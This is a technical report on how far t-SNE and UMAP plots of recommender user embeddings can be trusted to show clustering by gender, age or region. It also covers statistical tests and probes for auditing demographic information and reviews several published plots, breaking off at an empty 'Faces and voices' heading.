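Several groups have proved that t-SNE shows clusters when the clusters in the data are strong. Linderman and Steinerberger and, separately, Arora, Hu and Kothari gave conditions on the original data under which each real cluster becomes a separate cluster in the plot. Arora, Hu and Kothari's result covers a wide class of distributions, including well-separated Gaussian clouds. These theorems don't justify the reverse inference, from clusters in the plot to clusters in the vectors, which is the one a reader of a plot makes and the one Bergam and colleagues attack.

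In a review written after a 2024 seminar on the subject, De Bodt and colleagues defend the plots on different grounds, as a tool for exploration comparable to a microscope. People notice patterns in a picture that they would never have thought to test for. The reviewers give examples from their own research, including clusters of retracted papers in a map of abstracts. Plots also expose mistakes in the data, such as wrong labels and duplicated samples. And a published plot lets readers look at data that few of them would download.

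The reviewers observe that clustering algorithms attract less criticism than plots, although the algorithms force every point into a discrete group and arguably distort the data more. They attribute this to how convincing pictures are. They defend plots only within strict limits. In their view, researchers should not draw definitive conclusions about the data from a two-dimensional embedding, should run classification and clustering on higher-dimensional vectors, and should independently test every hypothesis that a plot suggests.

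The two papers disagree less than their tone suggests. The proofs by Bergam and colleagues concern what one can infer from a plot, and the reviewers agree that one should infer very little. Both groups accept using a t-SNE plot of users to form the hypothesis that listening habits differ by age. The usual check described at the start of this report goes further by treating the plot as a test of that hypothesis.

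### Groups that fail to appear

t-SNE can also miss clear clusters in real data. Bergam and colleagues cite Yang, Chen and Corander, who collected datasets where this happened even after reasonable tuning of the settings. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because clusters that are clear by ordinary standards can still be less separated than the proofs require, as they are in these datasets. Chari and Pachter reported that t-SNE and UMAP heavily distort distances in single-cell data and often misrepresent both neighbourhoods and clusters.

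Any flat map distorts the data to some extent. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, in *The Troubled Geometry of Data Visualization*, consider the network that links each point to its neighbours. For most such networks, keeping all neighbours close and all non-neighbours apart requires a number of dimensions that grows in proportion to the number of points. If some error is allowed, the number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of the number of points, but for a large dataset this is still more than two.

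Other failures come from the settings. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) split t-SNE into a stage that decides which points are neighbours and a stage that draws the map, so they can check before drawing anything whether a group could appear. They measure precision, the share of a point's total affinity that goes to points with the same label, and recall, which reflects whether points with the same label are linked to one another at all.

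The first test used three well-separated groups of 50 points. At perplexity 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and each group broke into many fragments. At perplexity 5, every group was connected. At 68, each point was linked to every other member of its group and to no other points, and at 80 the groups had begun to merge. At 149, only 37% of the affinity stayed within groups, and the plot no longer separated them.

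If a group has fewer members than the perplexity, t-SNE has to increase the width for each member until outsiders also count as neighbours. For example, if a region has only ten users and the perplexity is 30, t-SNE assigns much of each user's affinity to people from elsewhere, however distinctive the ten are.

Large groups have the opposite problem, because a low perplexity can split them into pieces. Van der Hoorn and colleagues plotted 19,029 nerve fibres from brain scans, each described by 40 numbers and belonging to one of eight bundles. At a perplexity of 30, the default in a popular software package, the plot split bundles into several pieces. Their search over settings suggested 606, but one bundle needed about 1,331 before all its fibres were connected. At 4,609 that bundle was denser, but others had lost their clear separation, so no single perplexity suited every group. Someone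 who plots thousands of users at the default setting might similarly see a dozen separate clusters of men and conclude that there are a dozen types, or that gender plays no role.

The analyst also chooses how to measure distance. t-SNE programs normally use straight-line distance, whereas matrix factorization compares users with films by a dot product. Cosine distance, a common alternative, ignores the length of a vector. If length reflects how much somebody watches, straight-line and cosine distance can group the same users differently.

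Random starting positions also affect the picture. Van der Hoorn and colleagues ran UMAP twice on the fibres with identical settings. One plot showed a bundle cut in two by another bundle, and the other showed it whole. The neighbour links within the bundle were well connected, so the split was an artefact of the drawing stage. Starting from PCA positions makes results more consistent, but the same distortion may appear every time.

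### What sizes, gaps and density mean

The area of a cluster on a t-SNE plot is a poor measure of how varied its members are. t-SNE sets a neighbourhood width for each user so that everyone has about the same effective number of neighbours. The width is narrow in dense regions and wide in sparse ones, which removes most of the difference in density before the plot is drawn. Suppose that older users of a music service all like similar songs, while younger users have very diverse tastes. If the two groups are the same size, they could still cover about the same area of the plot. Using a simple two-dimensional dataset, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) show in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* that t-SNE and UMAP separate the clusters well but don't preserve distances well, and that densMAP and UMATO preserve distances and density better.

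Distances between clusters are also unreliable. Users in different clusters have affinities close to zero whether they are moderately or extremely far apart, so the affinities contain almost no information about which clusters are near each other. The arrangement of the clusters depends largely on the points' starting positions. If a plot shows users from Spain beside users from Portugal and far from users from Japan, this may reflect their tastes or just chance. The axes have no meaning either, because rotating the plot leaves every distance on it unchanged.

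Empty space between clusters can make groups look more distinct than they are. When De Bodt and colleagues plotted the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations, t-SNE and UMAP formed separate clusters of people with shared recent ancestry. A child of parents from different continents may appear inside one of these clusters instead of between them. In the PCA plot, Central and South Americans, many of whom have European and African as well as indigenous ancestry, lay between the other groups. But the two axes of the PCA plot covered only 5.8% of the variance, and some groups that overlapped there separated along the third component.

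A t-SNE plot can also make gradual change look like separate groups. In a dataset of 20,300 cells from lab-grown developing brain tissue, the cells lie along a continuous path from younger to older. Methods designed for continuous structure showed this path, but UMAP emphasised separate clusters, and t-SNE did so even more. People's tastes presumably also change gradually with age, so a t-SNE plot of users may split a smooth age gradient into separate clusters and make generations look as if they have nothing in common.

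### Problems with colouring the dots

t-SNE and UMAP in their usual form don't use the demographic labels, which is a real strength: if users of one colour gather in one part of the page, the labels did not put them there. But the drawing and the reader's eye can both create false impressions at this stage.

When a plot has thousands of dots, many overlap, and the dots drawn last hide those underneath. In a plot of MovieLens 1M, a mixed region may look female if the women come last in the file, and the men may cover most of the women if they come last instead. De Bodt and colleagues recommend making the dots small and transparent, and drawing them either in random order or with the larger groups first.

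Unequal group sizes remain a problem even when every dot is visible. MovieLens 1M users are 71.7% men, so if their vectors contained no information about gender, a user's 30 neighbours would include 21 or 22 men on average. Men's dots would dominate the whole plot, women would look scattered, and a few patches would be almost entirely male by chance, which a reader might mistake for male clusters. To tell whether a region is a real male cluster, the reader would have to judge whether its share of men exceeds 71.7% by more than chance allows, which is very hard to do by eye.

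Using seven unrelated colours for seven age brackets can also mislead, because it makes a gradient in age look like a random mix. A scale that runs evenly from light to dark lets a reader see the gradient. The reviewers recommend a continuous scale for any continuous quantity.

A plot may also be correct when its colours don't match its clusters. Van der Hoorn and colleagues examined 735 examples from recordings of six human activities, with each example described by 561 numbers. The neighbour links suggested about three clusters, because several activities resembled one another. When an algorithm sorted the examples into three groups, those groups fitted the links much better than the six official labels did. The labels didn't match the plot because they weren't the main structure in the data. The same will often be true of gender, which probably affects most people's vectors much less than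 the genres they like do.

Trying t-SNE settings until men and women separate on the plot assumes that users cluster by gender, which is what the plot was meant to test. Van der Hoorn and colleagues do use labels to choose perplexity, which is reasonable for nerve fibres because anatomy gives grounds to expect one cluster per bundle. But they advise against tuning settings to fit groups that come from a clustering algorithm, because that could impose a structure the data don't have. This objection applies at least as strongly to demographic plots.

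Five perplexities, ten random starts and two methods make 100 plots of the same vectors, and researchers usually publish one. If each plot had a 5% chance of showing a convincing but spurious pattern, 20 independent plots would have a 64% chance of including at least one. Plots of the same vectors are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but readers cannot estimate it unless the researcher says how many plots there were. De Bodt and colleagues ask researchers to report the range of settings they tried and whether the result held across them, and to include extra plots in a supplement. They also suggest reporting the share of nearest neighbours that survived the projection, as a measure of how much of the original neighbourhood structure the plot preserves.

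## Testing for demographic information in the original vectors

A researcher who has the vectors and the labels can test whether the two are related without plotting them. Tests on the original vectors use every dimension, but they differ greatly in sensitivity. Some detect a difference only when the groups are well separated, while others can detect a small difference even when much larger ones are present.

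A simulated dataset shows how far the tests can disagree. Each user has a vector of 64 numbers, and the users are split evenly between groups A and B. On one axis, the group means are 2 apart, and the values within each group have a standard deviation of 1. Two other axes represent tastes unrelated to group, each with a variance of 9. The remaining 61 axes are noise, each with a variance of 1. Within each group, all the values are normally distributed and independent.

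All the group information is on one axis, and it is fairly strong. But someone looking for clusters would find none, even in a histogram of that axis, because two equal normal distributions whose means are exactly 2 standard deviations apart merge into a single flat-topped hump.

### Silhouette score by group

The simplest test computes the silhouette score with the demographic label as the grouping. The average squared distance between two users in the same group is twice the sum of the variances, or 2 × (9 + 9 + 62) = 160. For users in different groups, it is 164. Taking square roots gives distances of about 12.6 and 12.8, so the silhouette score is about 0.01.

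The score is so low because a distance adds up the differences on all 64 axes, 63 of which are unrelated to group. A clearly positive score is good evidence that groups are separate, but a score near zero rules out very little, and a probe may still predict group accurately.

### k-means and V-measure

A researcher can also cluster the users without the labels, then check whether the clusters match the labels. The usual algorithm, k-means, divides users into k clusters to minimise the total squared distance between users and the centre of their cluster.

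Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, proposed a score for the match. It combines two quantities:

homogeneity h = 1 − H(C|K) / H(C)

completeness c = 1 − H(K|C) / H(K)

V = 2hc / (h + c)

Here C is the label, K is the cluster and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(C|K) is the uncertainty about a user's label that remains once we know their cluster. Homogeneity is 1 when every cluster contains only one group, and completeness is 1 when every group lies in only one cluster. Both scores are needed because putting each user in their own cluster gives perfect homogeneity but poor completeness.

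In the simulated data, k-means with two clusters splits the users by taste because that split removes the most variance. Cutting a normally distributed axis at its mean removes about 64% of its variance, so a cut across a taste axis removes 5.7 of the total variance of 81, while a cut across the group axis would remove only about 1.4. The clusters are therefore almost unrelated to group, and V is close to 0. The taste axes also come first in PCA, which ranks axes by variance. The group axis has a variance of 2, half of it from the difference between the group means, so it comes third and a two-dimensional PCA plot leaves it out.

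V can also be low when clusters and labels are clearly related. If k-means had cut the group axis in the middle, 16% of each group would be on the wrong side, and V would be only 0.37. In the earlier example of two clumps of MovieLens users, one 80% men and the other 60% men, V is about 0.04.

V tends to rise with the number of clusters even when the labels are random, so a researcher should compare it with the value for shuffled labels. A low V means that the main divisions among users are not demographic, though a smaller division still could be.

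*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) gives an example of this test correcting the impression left by a plot. The recommender in the study reads a written profile of each user, and a UMAP plot of its internal vectors showed well-separated groups. The researchers labelled 1,500 users by the genre they had reviewed most and compared these labels with k-means clusters of the vectors. The normalised mutual information, which equals V when V's two parts are averaged arithmetically, was 0.0038. The groups reflected the wording of the profiles rather than the users' tastes.

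### Nearest neighbours and permutation tests

Neighbours can reveal a difference that is too small to form clusters. For each of N users, we find the k nearest other users and count how many have the same label. Cabaña, Estrada and colleagues (2016), in *Permutation tests in the two-sample problem for functional data*, describe this statistic, which Schilling introduced:

T = (number of neighbour pairs with the same label) / (N × k)

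If the labels have nothing to do with the vectors, and the groups have m and n members, the expected value is

E[T] = (m(m − 1) + n(n − 1)) / (N(N − 1))

With two groups of equal size, an average of almost exactly 50% of a user's neighbours would belong to the same group by chance. For gender in MovieLens 1M the figure is 59.4%, so a researcher who finds that 59% of neighbours share a user's gender has found no evidence of clustering by gender.

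A permutation test shows whether T is higher than chance would explain. The researcher shuffles the labels among the users, recomputes T, and repeats this a few thousand times. The vectors don't change, so the slow part, finding the neighbours, happens only once. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with T at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Bento and colleagues use the same add-one correction in their test of word associations for individual authors. It prevents a p-value of zero, which can't be established with a finite number of shuffles. They also use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant. A company that tests twenty attributes needs a similar procedure, because it should expect about one p-value below 0.05 by chance.

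With 2,000 simulated users and k = 10, roughly 60% of neighbours belong to the same group. With shuffled labels, this share would rarely be more than one percentage point from 50%, so the test easily detects the difference. A user's nearest neighbours are close on most axes, including the group axis, so they are slightly more likely to belong to the same group.

Chen (2026), in *Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing*, gives an exact formula for the chance that a user's single nearest neighbour is in the same group, when that group has m members and the other has n:

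P = (m − 1) ∫ [1 − F_same(t)]^(m−2) [1 − F_other(t)]^n dF_same(t)

F_same(t) is the probability that a random member of the user's own group is within distance t, and F_other(t) is the same probability for a random member of the other group. The integral covers every distance at which one particular member of the user's group could be the nearest, with everyone else farther away. The factor m − 1 is the number of members of that group who could be the nearest.

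Chen's results also show that the test is weak at detecting small differences. For two equal Gaussian groups, the smallest difference in means that it can detect shrinks as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of users. The best methods that assume the right distribution achieve N^(−1/2). To detect a difference half as large, the neighbour test therefore needs 16 times as many users, compared with four times as many for those methods.

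The overall share T can also miss a large difference in spread. Suppose younger and older users have the same average vector in 64 dimensions, but the younger users' values have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1. Most of the nearest neighbours of both groups are then older users, because older users are packed more tightly. The same-group share is very high for older users and very low for younger ones, and the average is close to 50%. Chen's test avoids this problem by using the difference between the groups as well as the total. A test by Mondal and colleagues, reviewed in *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), also avoids it by measuring how far each group's share departs from its own chance value. The simplest precaution is to report each group's share separately.

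### Linear probes

A linear probe learns a weight for each coordinate of the vector and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

P(group A | u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·u + b)))

If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are w = Σ⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B), where μ_A and μ_B are the group means. With equal groups, the accuracy is

Φ(δ/2), where δ² = (μ_A − μ_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_A − μ_B)

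Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and δ is the distance between the means measured in standard deviations. In the simulated data δ = 2, so the best linear probe is right about 84% of the time and has an AUROC of about 0.92.

The probe detects demographic information that the silhouette score misses because it can give zero weight to the 63 irrelevant axes. Raising the variance of the taste axes from 9 to 900 would leave the probe's accuracy at 84%, while the silhouette score would fall almost to zero. The probe uses the labels to find the relevant direction, but k-means and PCA don't use labels.

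If a linear probe does no better than chance, the groups may still differ in a way that no weighted sum captures, or the researcher may have had too few labelled users to find the right weights.

### Nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network or a set of decision trees, can also use curved boundaries and combinations of coordinates. In the example of younger and older users with the same average vector, a linear probe can do no better than chance, but a probe that uses the length of the vector is right about 85% of the time. In the 64-dimensional example with groups A and B, nonlinear probes can't improve on linear ones, because 84% is the best that any method can do.

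More flexible probes are not always more sensitive in practice. Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, warn that a badly overfitted classifier may classify new users almost at random and return an AUROC of 0.5, which looks like proof that the demographic information is absent. In toy tests where a plain average of the inputs would have given an AUROC of about 0.6, their neural classifiers routinely failed to beat 0.5 once a few noisy dimensions were added. They recommend trusting whichever method gives the highest average score, however simple it is.

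Even when several good probes find no demographic information, the result applies only to those probes and that number of users. A better classifier, or ten times as many labels, might still find some.

### How probe scores mislead

Unequal group sizes inflate accuracy. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports up to 76.4% accuracy in inferring gender on MovieLens 1M from recommendation lists rather than embeddings. That is less than 5 percentage points above the majority baseline of 71.7%. A classifier could reach about the same accuracy by correctly identifying 95% of men but only 29% of women. Accuracy for each group, or AUROC, would show this weakness.

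A probe can score below the majority baseline even when the vectors contain some information about the attribute. Mamie and van den Bergh trained a linear probe to predict a user's favourite genre and got 44.9% accuracy, which was below the majority baseline of 53.0% but above the 40.6% they got with shuffled labels. The vectors probably contained some information about favourite genre, but too little to be useful.

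**Small samples** can make the vectors appear to contain more or less demographic information than they do. With 100 users and 64 coordinates, a linear probe can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if users were assigned to them at random, so high accuracy on the training users isn't evidence of demographic information. A standard linear discriminant trained on 100 of the simulated users would classify only about 68% of new users correctly. With 1,000 training users, it would reach about 83%, close to the maximum. If the test set has only 100 users, a measured accuracy of 84% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

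Probes can learn the task themselves when the same items appear in both training and test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's vectors. In what they call a control task, they gave each distinct word a random label, which a probe could predict only by memorising it. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

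A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its control accuracy to 80.6% but hardly affected its accuracy on the real task.

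A probe trained on user embeddings can likewise memorise individual people. If a platform stores a vector for each user every month, and January is in the training data while February is in the test data, a flexible probe can match a user's February vector to their January one and reuse the label. Keeping all of a person's vectors on the same side of the split prevents this. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes the same point about words, noting that when no test word appears in training, memorising words doesn't help the probe and the control task no longer serves a purpose.

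Researchers also disagree about how useful selectivity is. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that choosing probes for high selectivity just favours those that are bad at memorising, and sees no reason to penalise memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control tasks would rank its own method as the least selective, which contradicted its other results. It questions the assumption that a representation can't help with random labels. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes the more cautious view that when selectivity is low, we can't tell what a probe relied on. Most of this dispute doesn't matter for user embeddings if the probe is trained and tested on different people.

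Confounders are harder to deal with. Suppose half the users live in a country where 70% of the platform's users are men, and the other half in a country where 30% are. If the vectors encode country and nothing else, a gender probe will be right 70% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. Within either country, it will do no better than always guessing the majority gender.

Activity level and a liking for popular items can have the same effect. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) used artificial users with either popular or obscure items in their histories, and a linear probe on a recommender's internal activations told the two groups apart with nearly 100% accuracy. If men on a platform watch more obscure films than women, a gender probe may mostly be measuring a preference for obscure films.

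One remedy is to shuffle labels within groups of similar users. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this method with probes that predict whether an intervention with one of a language model's hidden states will succeed. Interventions with states from early in the model's chain of reasoning succeed more often than those with later states, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. The probes trained on the real labels scored higher than the controls by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for another, so they were using information beyond position.

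For gender, we would shuffle the labels among users with the same country and a similar activity level. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use country and activity to predict them, so if a probe trained on the true labels does better, the difference comes from something else. The groups can't be too small, since shuffling a group of one changes nothing.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

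Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score means little until we know what simple inputs could predict and what the full input could predict. The floor is the score that simple inputs reach without the model's representation. The ceiling is the best score that anything could reach from everything the model received. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom, and places the probe's score within it:

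U = (R²_H − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

R²_H is the share of variance in the attribute that a probe on the representation H explains. It suits numeric attributes such as age in years. For categories, Garg uses accuracy instead. U is 0 when the probe does no better than the simple inputs and 1 when it recovers all the available information.

The correction can change how results compare. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, on several datasets. On one, the probe scored 0.81 against a floor of 0.60, recovering 57% of the headroom. On another, it scored only 0.57, but the floor was 0.13, so it recovered 52%. The probe recovered a similar share of the headroom on both datasets, even though its raw scores were far apart.

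The choice of baseline depends on the question. For a user embedding, the main options are these:

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common group | Do the vectors predict the attribute at all? |
| Activity level and country | Do the vectors contain more than these obvious correlates? |
| The raw history, such as a count of plays for each item | Does the model add anything that a simple classifier could not get from the history? |
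| An untrained copy of the model, given the same history | Did training add the information, or would almost any mixture of the history preserve it? |

Suppose activity level and country explain 10% of the variance in age, the full history explains 50%, and the vectors explain 34%. Then U = (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.6, so the vectors recover 60% of the additional variance that the history explains beyond activity level and country. Now suppose simple item counts explain 45%. With those as the floor, U = (0.34 − 0.45) / (0.50 − 0.45) = −2.2. U is negative because the vectors predict age less well than the item counts do. Its size means little because the gap between the floor and the full history is so small, and in such cases Garg compares the raw scores.

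In theory, vectors computed from a user's history can't reveal more about that user than the history does. In practice, a classifier trained on the vectors often predicts demographics better than a simple classifier trained on the history, because the embedding model has learned from millions of unlabelled users which items go together. A classifier can't learn this from a few hundred labelled users. "Added by the model" can therefore mean that the model made information already in the history easier to extract.

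The floor and the ceiling are both estimates, and U will usually come out too high if the classifier behind either one is too weak. Garg recommends choosing the baselines before looking at any probe score, and reporting several, from poorest to richest, when no single one is obviously right. For instance, a floor based on wording alone accounts for most of the published accuracy of probes that predict a chatbot user's demographics.

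A privacy auditor, by contrast, is concerned with total decodability, which is how well the best available probe predicts the attribute. If someone steals a file of vectors and can infer gender from it with 78% accuracy, the users are exposed whether the model added that information or passed it on from their histories. A floor of 78% from the histories alone would be no defence unless the thief already had those histories.

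### Testing whether the model uses the information

None of these tests shows that a recommender uses gender, because a probe can rely on directions in the vectors that the system ignores, as in the earlier example of the bank's risk score. Vassøy and colleagues point out that two groups' vectors could be fully separable and still produce identical recommendations, for example if the groups differed only in the last binary digit of a coordinate.

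Vassøy and colleagues also found a milder version of this in real data. They trained recommenders on MovieLens 1M with varying pressure to hide gender and age, then tried to predict both attributes from the vectors and from each user's top 40 recommendations. When the AUROC for the vectors had fallen to about 0.6, the AUROC for the recommendations was approaching 0.5. Models with the same AUROC for the vectors also had different AUROCs for the recommendations. They conclude that the AUROC for the vectors is at best an upper limit on how much demographics can influence recommendations.

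Suppose v is a vector of length 1 that points along the group difference. A researcher testing for use can change the encoded information in two simple ways:

removing the direction: u′ = u − (u·v)v

shifting along it: u′ = u + αv

In a recommender that scores items with a dot product, the shift changes the score of an item with vector q by α(v·q). If v·q is the same for every item, the ranking doesn't change. Otherwise, some items can rise in the ranking and others fall.

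Mamie and van den Bergh did this with taste instead of demographics. They shifted their recommender's internal vectors from romance towards crime, and their probe's probability for "crime" rose from 0.064 to 1.000. This rise is unsurprising, since they had moved the vectors along the direction the probe relies on. But the average rank of crime titles among 330 candidates moved by at most 0.2 places, probably because the recommender barely personalised its rankings. When it had to rank an item the user had chosen against 99 others, it did little or no better than chance.

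Men and women differ in many tastes, and the direction between their average vectors includes all of those differences. If removing that direction changes the recommendations, the recommender could be responding to a taste for war films, for example, rather than to gender itself. Shifting the vectors by the same amount in random directions shows how much the outputs change under any shift of that size. Shifting them along specific tastes can help narrow down the cause.

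Where a model accepts text, researchers can change the input instead. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tests recommenders built on language models by keeping a user's stated preferences fixed and changing only a sentence such as "The user is a woman" to "The user is a man". It then compares the change in the model's hidden state with the change in its recommendations. This isolates the effect of stated gender but doesn't test how the model uses a gender it could infer from behaviour.

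Beattie and colleagues note that companies often feed a recommender's vectors into other models. Each model may use different directions in the vectors, so a test of the recommender is weak evidence about an advertising model that receives the same vectors.

### An audit procedure

1. Decide whether the question is about privacy, about what the model adds, or about use. Record where the labels came from and what inputs the model had, and choose the baselines before computing any scores.
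2. Remove users with no history. Split the rest by person into a training set, a set for choosing the probe's settings, and a test set.
3. Report the size of each group, the majority baseline and the number of test users.
4. Compute the share of same-group nearest neighbours for each group separately, with a permutation test.
5. Train a linear probe and at least one nonlinear probe. Report AUROC on the test set with a confidence interval, and treat the best probe as the minimum that an attacker could achieve.
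6. Retrain the probes with shuffled labels, then with labels shuffled among users of similar activity in the same country. The fully shuffled version should score at chance, and if it doesn't, look for a leak between training and test data.
7. For a question about what the model adds, report the floor and the ceiling next to the raw score, and U if the headroom is large enough.
8. For a question about use, remove or shift the group direction and measure how the final outputs change, compared with random directions. Repeat this for every system that receives the vectors.
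9. Report a null result together with the kinds of probe and the number of labelled users behind it.

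## What published plots of users by gender, age and region have shown

Most of the researchers who made the plots in this section wanted to show that a model had captured something about people, not to audit it, so they counted a visible cluster of women as a success. The plots date mostly from 2018 to 2023. Several came with a second measurement on the original vectors, which lets us check what the plot appears to show.

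### Opposite corners in MovieLens

Hu and Yang (2020), in *PrivNet*, tried to remove clustering by gender and age. They studied a recommender that learns from people's ratings of older films and passes user vectors to a second recommender, which suggests newer films. Anyone who receives those vectors might use them to infer gender or age. Each user's vector is a weighted average of the vectors of up to ten films the user liked, and neither gender nor age is an input. To hide both attributes, Hu and Yang trained the recommender against a simulated attacker, a method called adversarial training.

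Hu and Yang made t-SNE plots of 4,726 MovieLens users. Without a simulated attacker, women gathered in the top-left corner and men in the bottom-right, but the two groups were more mixed with the attacker. Hu and Yang then split the users into two clusters with k-means and measured how well the clusters matched gender. The V-measure, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.0119 without the attacker and 0.0027 with it.

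Two clusters of equal size would have a V of 0.0119 if one was about 77% men and the other about 66%. For a V of 0.0027, the shares would be about 74% and 69%. Shuffled labels would give a V well below 0.001 with this many users, so neither result is pure chance. But most readers who saw women in one corner of a plot and men in another would expect the clusters to differ by more than 11 percentage points.

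The plot and the V-measure don't strictly contradict each other. k-means may have split the users by taste in film instead of gender, as in the simulated data earlier, and t-SNE may have exaggerated the separation. The attack scores are more informative, because they measure how well a small neural network could infer the attributes of users it was not trained on.

Hu and Yang report precision, recall and F1, each averaged over the groups in proportion to their size. Recall is the share of a group's members that the attacker identifies, so its weighted average is the attacker's accuracy. They give no majority baselines. The baselines in the table are for all of MovieLens 1M, which appears to be the source of their 5,967 users.

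| Data and attribute | Accuracy without protection | Accuracy with protection | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, gender | 75.6% | 72.5% | 71.7% |
| MovieLens, age (three groups) | 65.3% | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| Foursquare, gender | 75.4% | 71.1% | not reported |

Without protection, the attacker beat the gender baseline by about 4 percentage points. If men's and women's vectors formed two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, the best possible attacker would reach 75.6% accuracy when the group averages were about one standard deviation apart in the direction that best separates them. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76. A difference of that size could make men and women lean towards opposite sides of a plot, but the two groups would still overlap heavily. The plot was therefore reasonable evidence that the vectors encode gender, but it did not reliably show how distinct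 the groups were.

Hu and Yang describe the plotted vectors both as the representations that the first recommender transfers and as the output of an earlier stage, so the attacker may not have used exactly the vectors in the plot.

Some of the gender information comes from films that only one gender rated. Hu and Yang count 350 films rated only by men and 50 rated only by women. But most of the users are men, so many obscure films would have only male raters even if men and women had the same tastes.

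On Foursquare, a service where people check in at places they visit, the effect of the protection depends on the measure. The attacker's accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points, but its F1 fell only from 68.5 to 68.1. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the attacker's guesses for a group that are correct, and is lower when the attacker ignores the smaller group. An attacker that starts guessing the smaller group more often can therefore lose accuracy but keep its F1. Hu and Yang describe the drop as significant on all three measures, which is hard to accept for a 0.4-point change in F1. On MovieLens, the protected F1 for gender was 62.0, close to the 60 that an attacker would get by always guessing "man".

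### Women in three clusters on Reddit

In *Author2Vec*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2020) built user embeddings from Reddit posts. BERT turns each post into a vector, and a second network combines each user's post vectors into one vector of 768 numbers, most of them zero. The training task was to identify which of about 10,000 users had written a given set of posts, and it used no gender labels.

Wu and colleagues then computed vectors for 4,802 other users, 4,073 men and 729 women. In the t-SNE plot, the women formed three clear clusters. A small neural network trained on the vectors predicted gender with a weighted F1 of 0.933, and 0.897 when trained on only 480 users. Always guessing "man" would score about 0.78. Together, the plot and the classifier results are strong evidence that the vectors encode gender.

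The three clusters may not represent three kinds of women, because t-SNE may have split a single group of 729 into pieces. A classifier's score can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it would be high in both cases.

It is less clear that the gender signal comes from writing style. The labelled users came from RateMe, a forum where people post selfies with their age and gender, and the labels come from those posts. Wu and colleagues collected up to 500 recent posts per user and don't mention removing posts in which users state their gender. In a later test on depression, they did delete every post that mentioned it. If the RateMe posts stayed in, some of the 0.933 reflects what users said about themselves. Someone who stole the vectors could still infer gender, but the result would tell us less about what ordinary posts reveal.

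The depression test also shows that the description of a plot is a poor guide to the strength of the signal. Wu and colleagues saw "a clear polarization" between the vectors of depressed and non-depressed users. With 3,000 people in each group, their best classifier reached an F1 of 0.72, where random guessing would get 0.5. They described the gender plot in much the same language, though the classifier did far better on gender.

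### Cities on Snapchat

Region has had less attention than gender. Sankar (2021), in *Sparsity-Aware Neural User Behavior Modeling in Online Interaction Platforms*, compared models that suggest friends on Snapchat. The simplest model used only a user's own features, such as age, gender, languages, interests and activity. Two graph neural networks also used the features of the user's friends. One weighted all friends equally, while the other, Sankar's GraFRank, gave some more weight than others, partly according to how they communicated.

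Sankar picked random users from three cities and coloured a t-SNE plot of each model's vectors by city. The features-only model showed no geographic grouping. Both graph networks grouped users by city, and GraFRank separated the cities most cleanly.

All three models had access to the same kinds of user features, so the difference between the plots suggests that friendships produced the city clusters. Each network averages twice, first over up to 15 friends and then over up to 15 friends of each of those, so a vector can reflect more than 200 people. Two strangers in the same city probably have overlapping sets of friends and friends of friends, and averaging removes much of what is unique to each of them.

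The evidence is incomplete, however. Sankar gives only examples of the profile features. City isn't among them, so it probably wasn't an input, but it could have been. The plots come without a score, and a probe might well have predicted city from the features-only vectors too. Telling three separate cities apart is also an easy test, since few friendships cross between them. Neighbourhoods within one city would be harder.

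### A weight-loss site that already knew gender and age

In *Spoiled for Choice?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a recommender that suggests challenges, such as jogging for 30 minutes a day, to users of a US weight-loss site. In their t-SNE plot, users formed long strings of dots, and each string typically contained one gender. Older users were mostly at the two sides and younger ones in the middle.

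The model's inputs included gender and age, along with starting weight and length of membership, so the plot is not evidence that eating and exercise habits reveal a user's gender or age.

The strings are also misleading because one person can contribute many dots. The model computes a new vector for each user as their weight and activity change, and the data cover 16 weeks. When Zhou and colleagues plotted a few individuals separately, each person's dots formed a trajectory. A string of dots in the colour for women may therefore come from one woman, since all her dots share that colour. Judging how well the plot separates men from women requires counting people, which is impossible from the dots.

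Two comparison models in the same experiment produced plots with no clear pattern. One learned only from the challenges that users had chosen, which made it the version that could have tested whether behaviour reveals gender. The other took gender and age as inputs. Zhou and colleagues treat both results as signs of a weaker model. For an auditor, they are a warning that an attribute may not be visible in a plot even when the model received it directly.

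### Faces and voices

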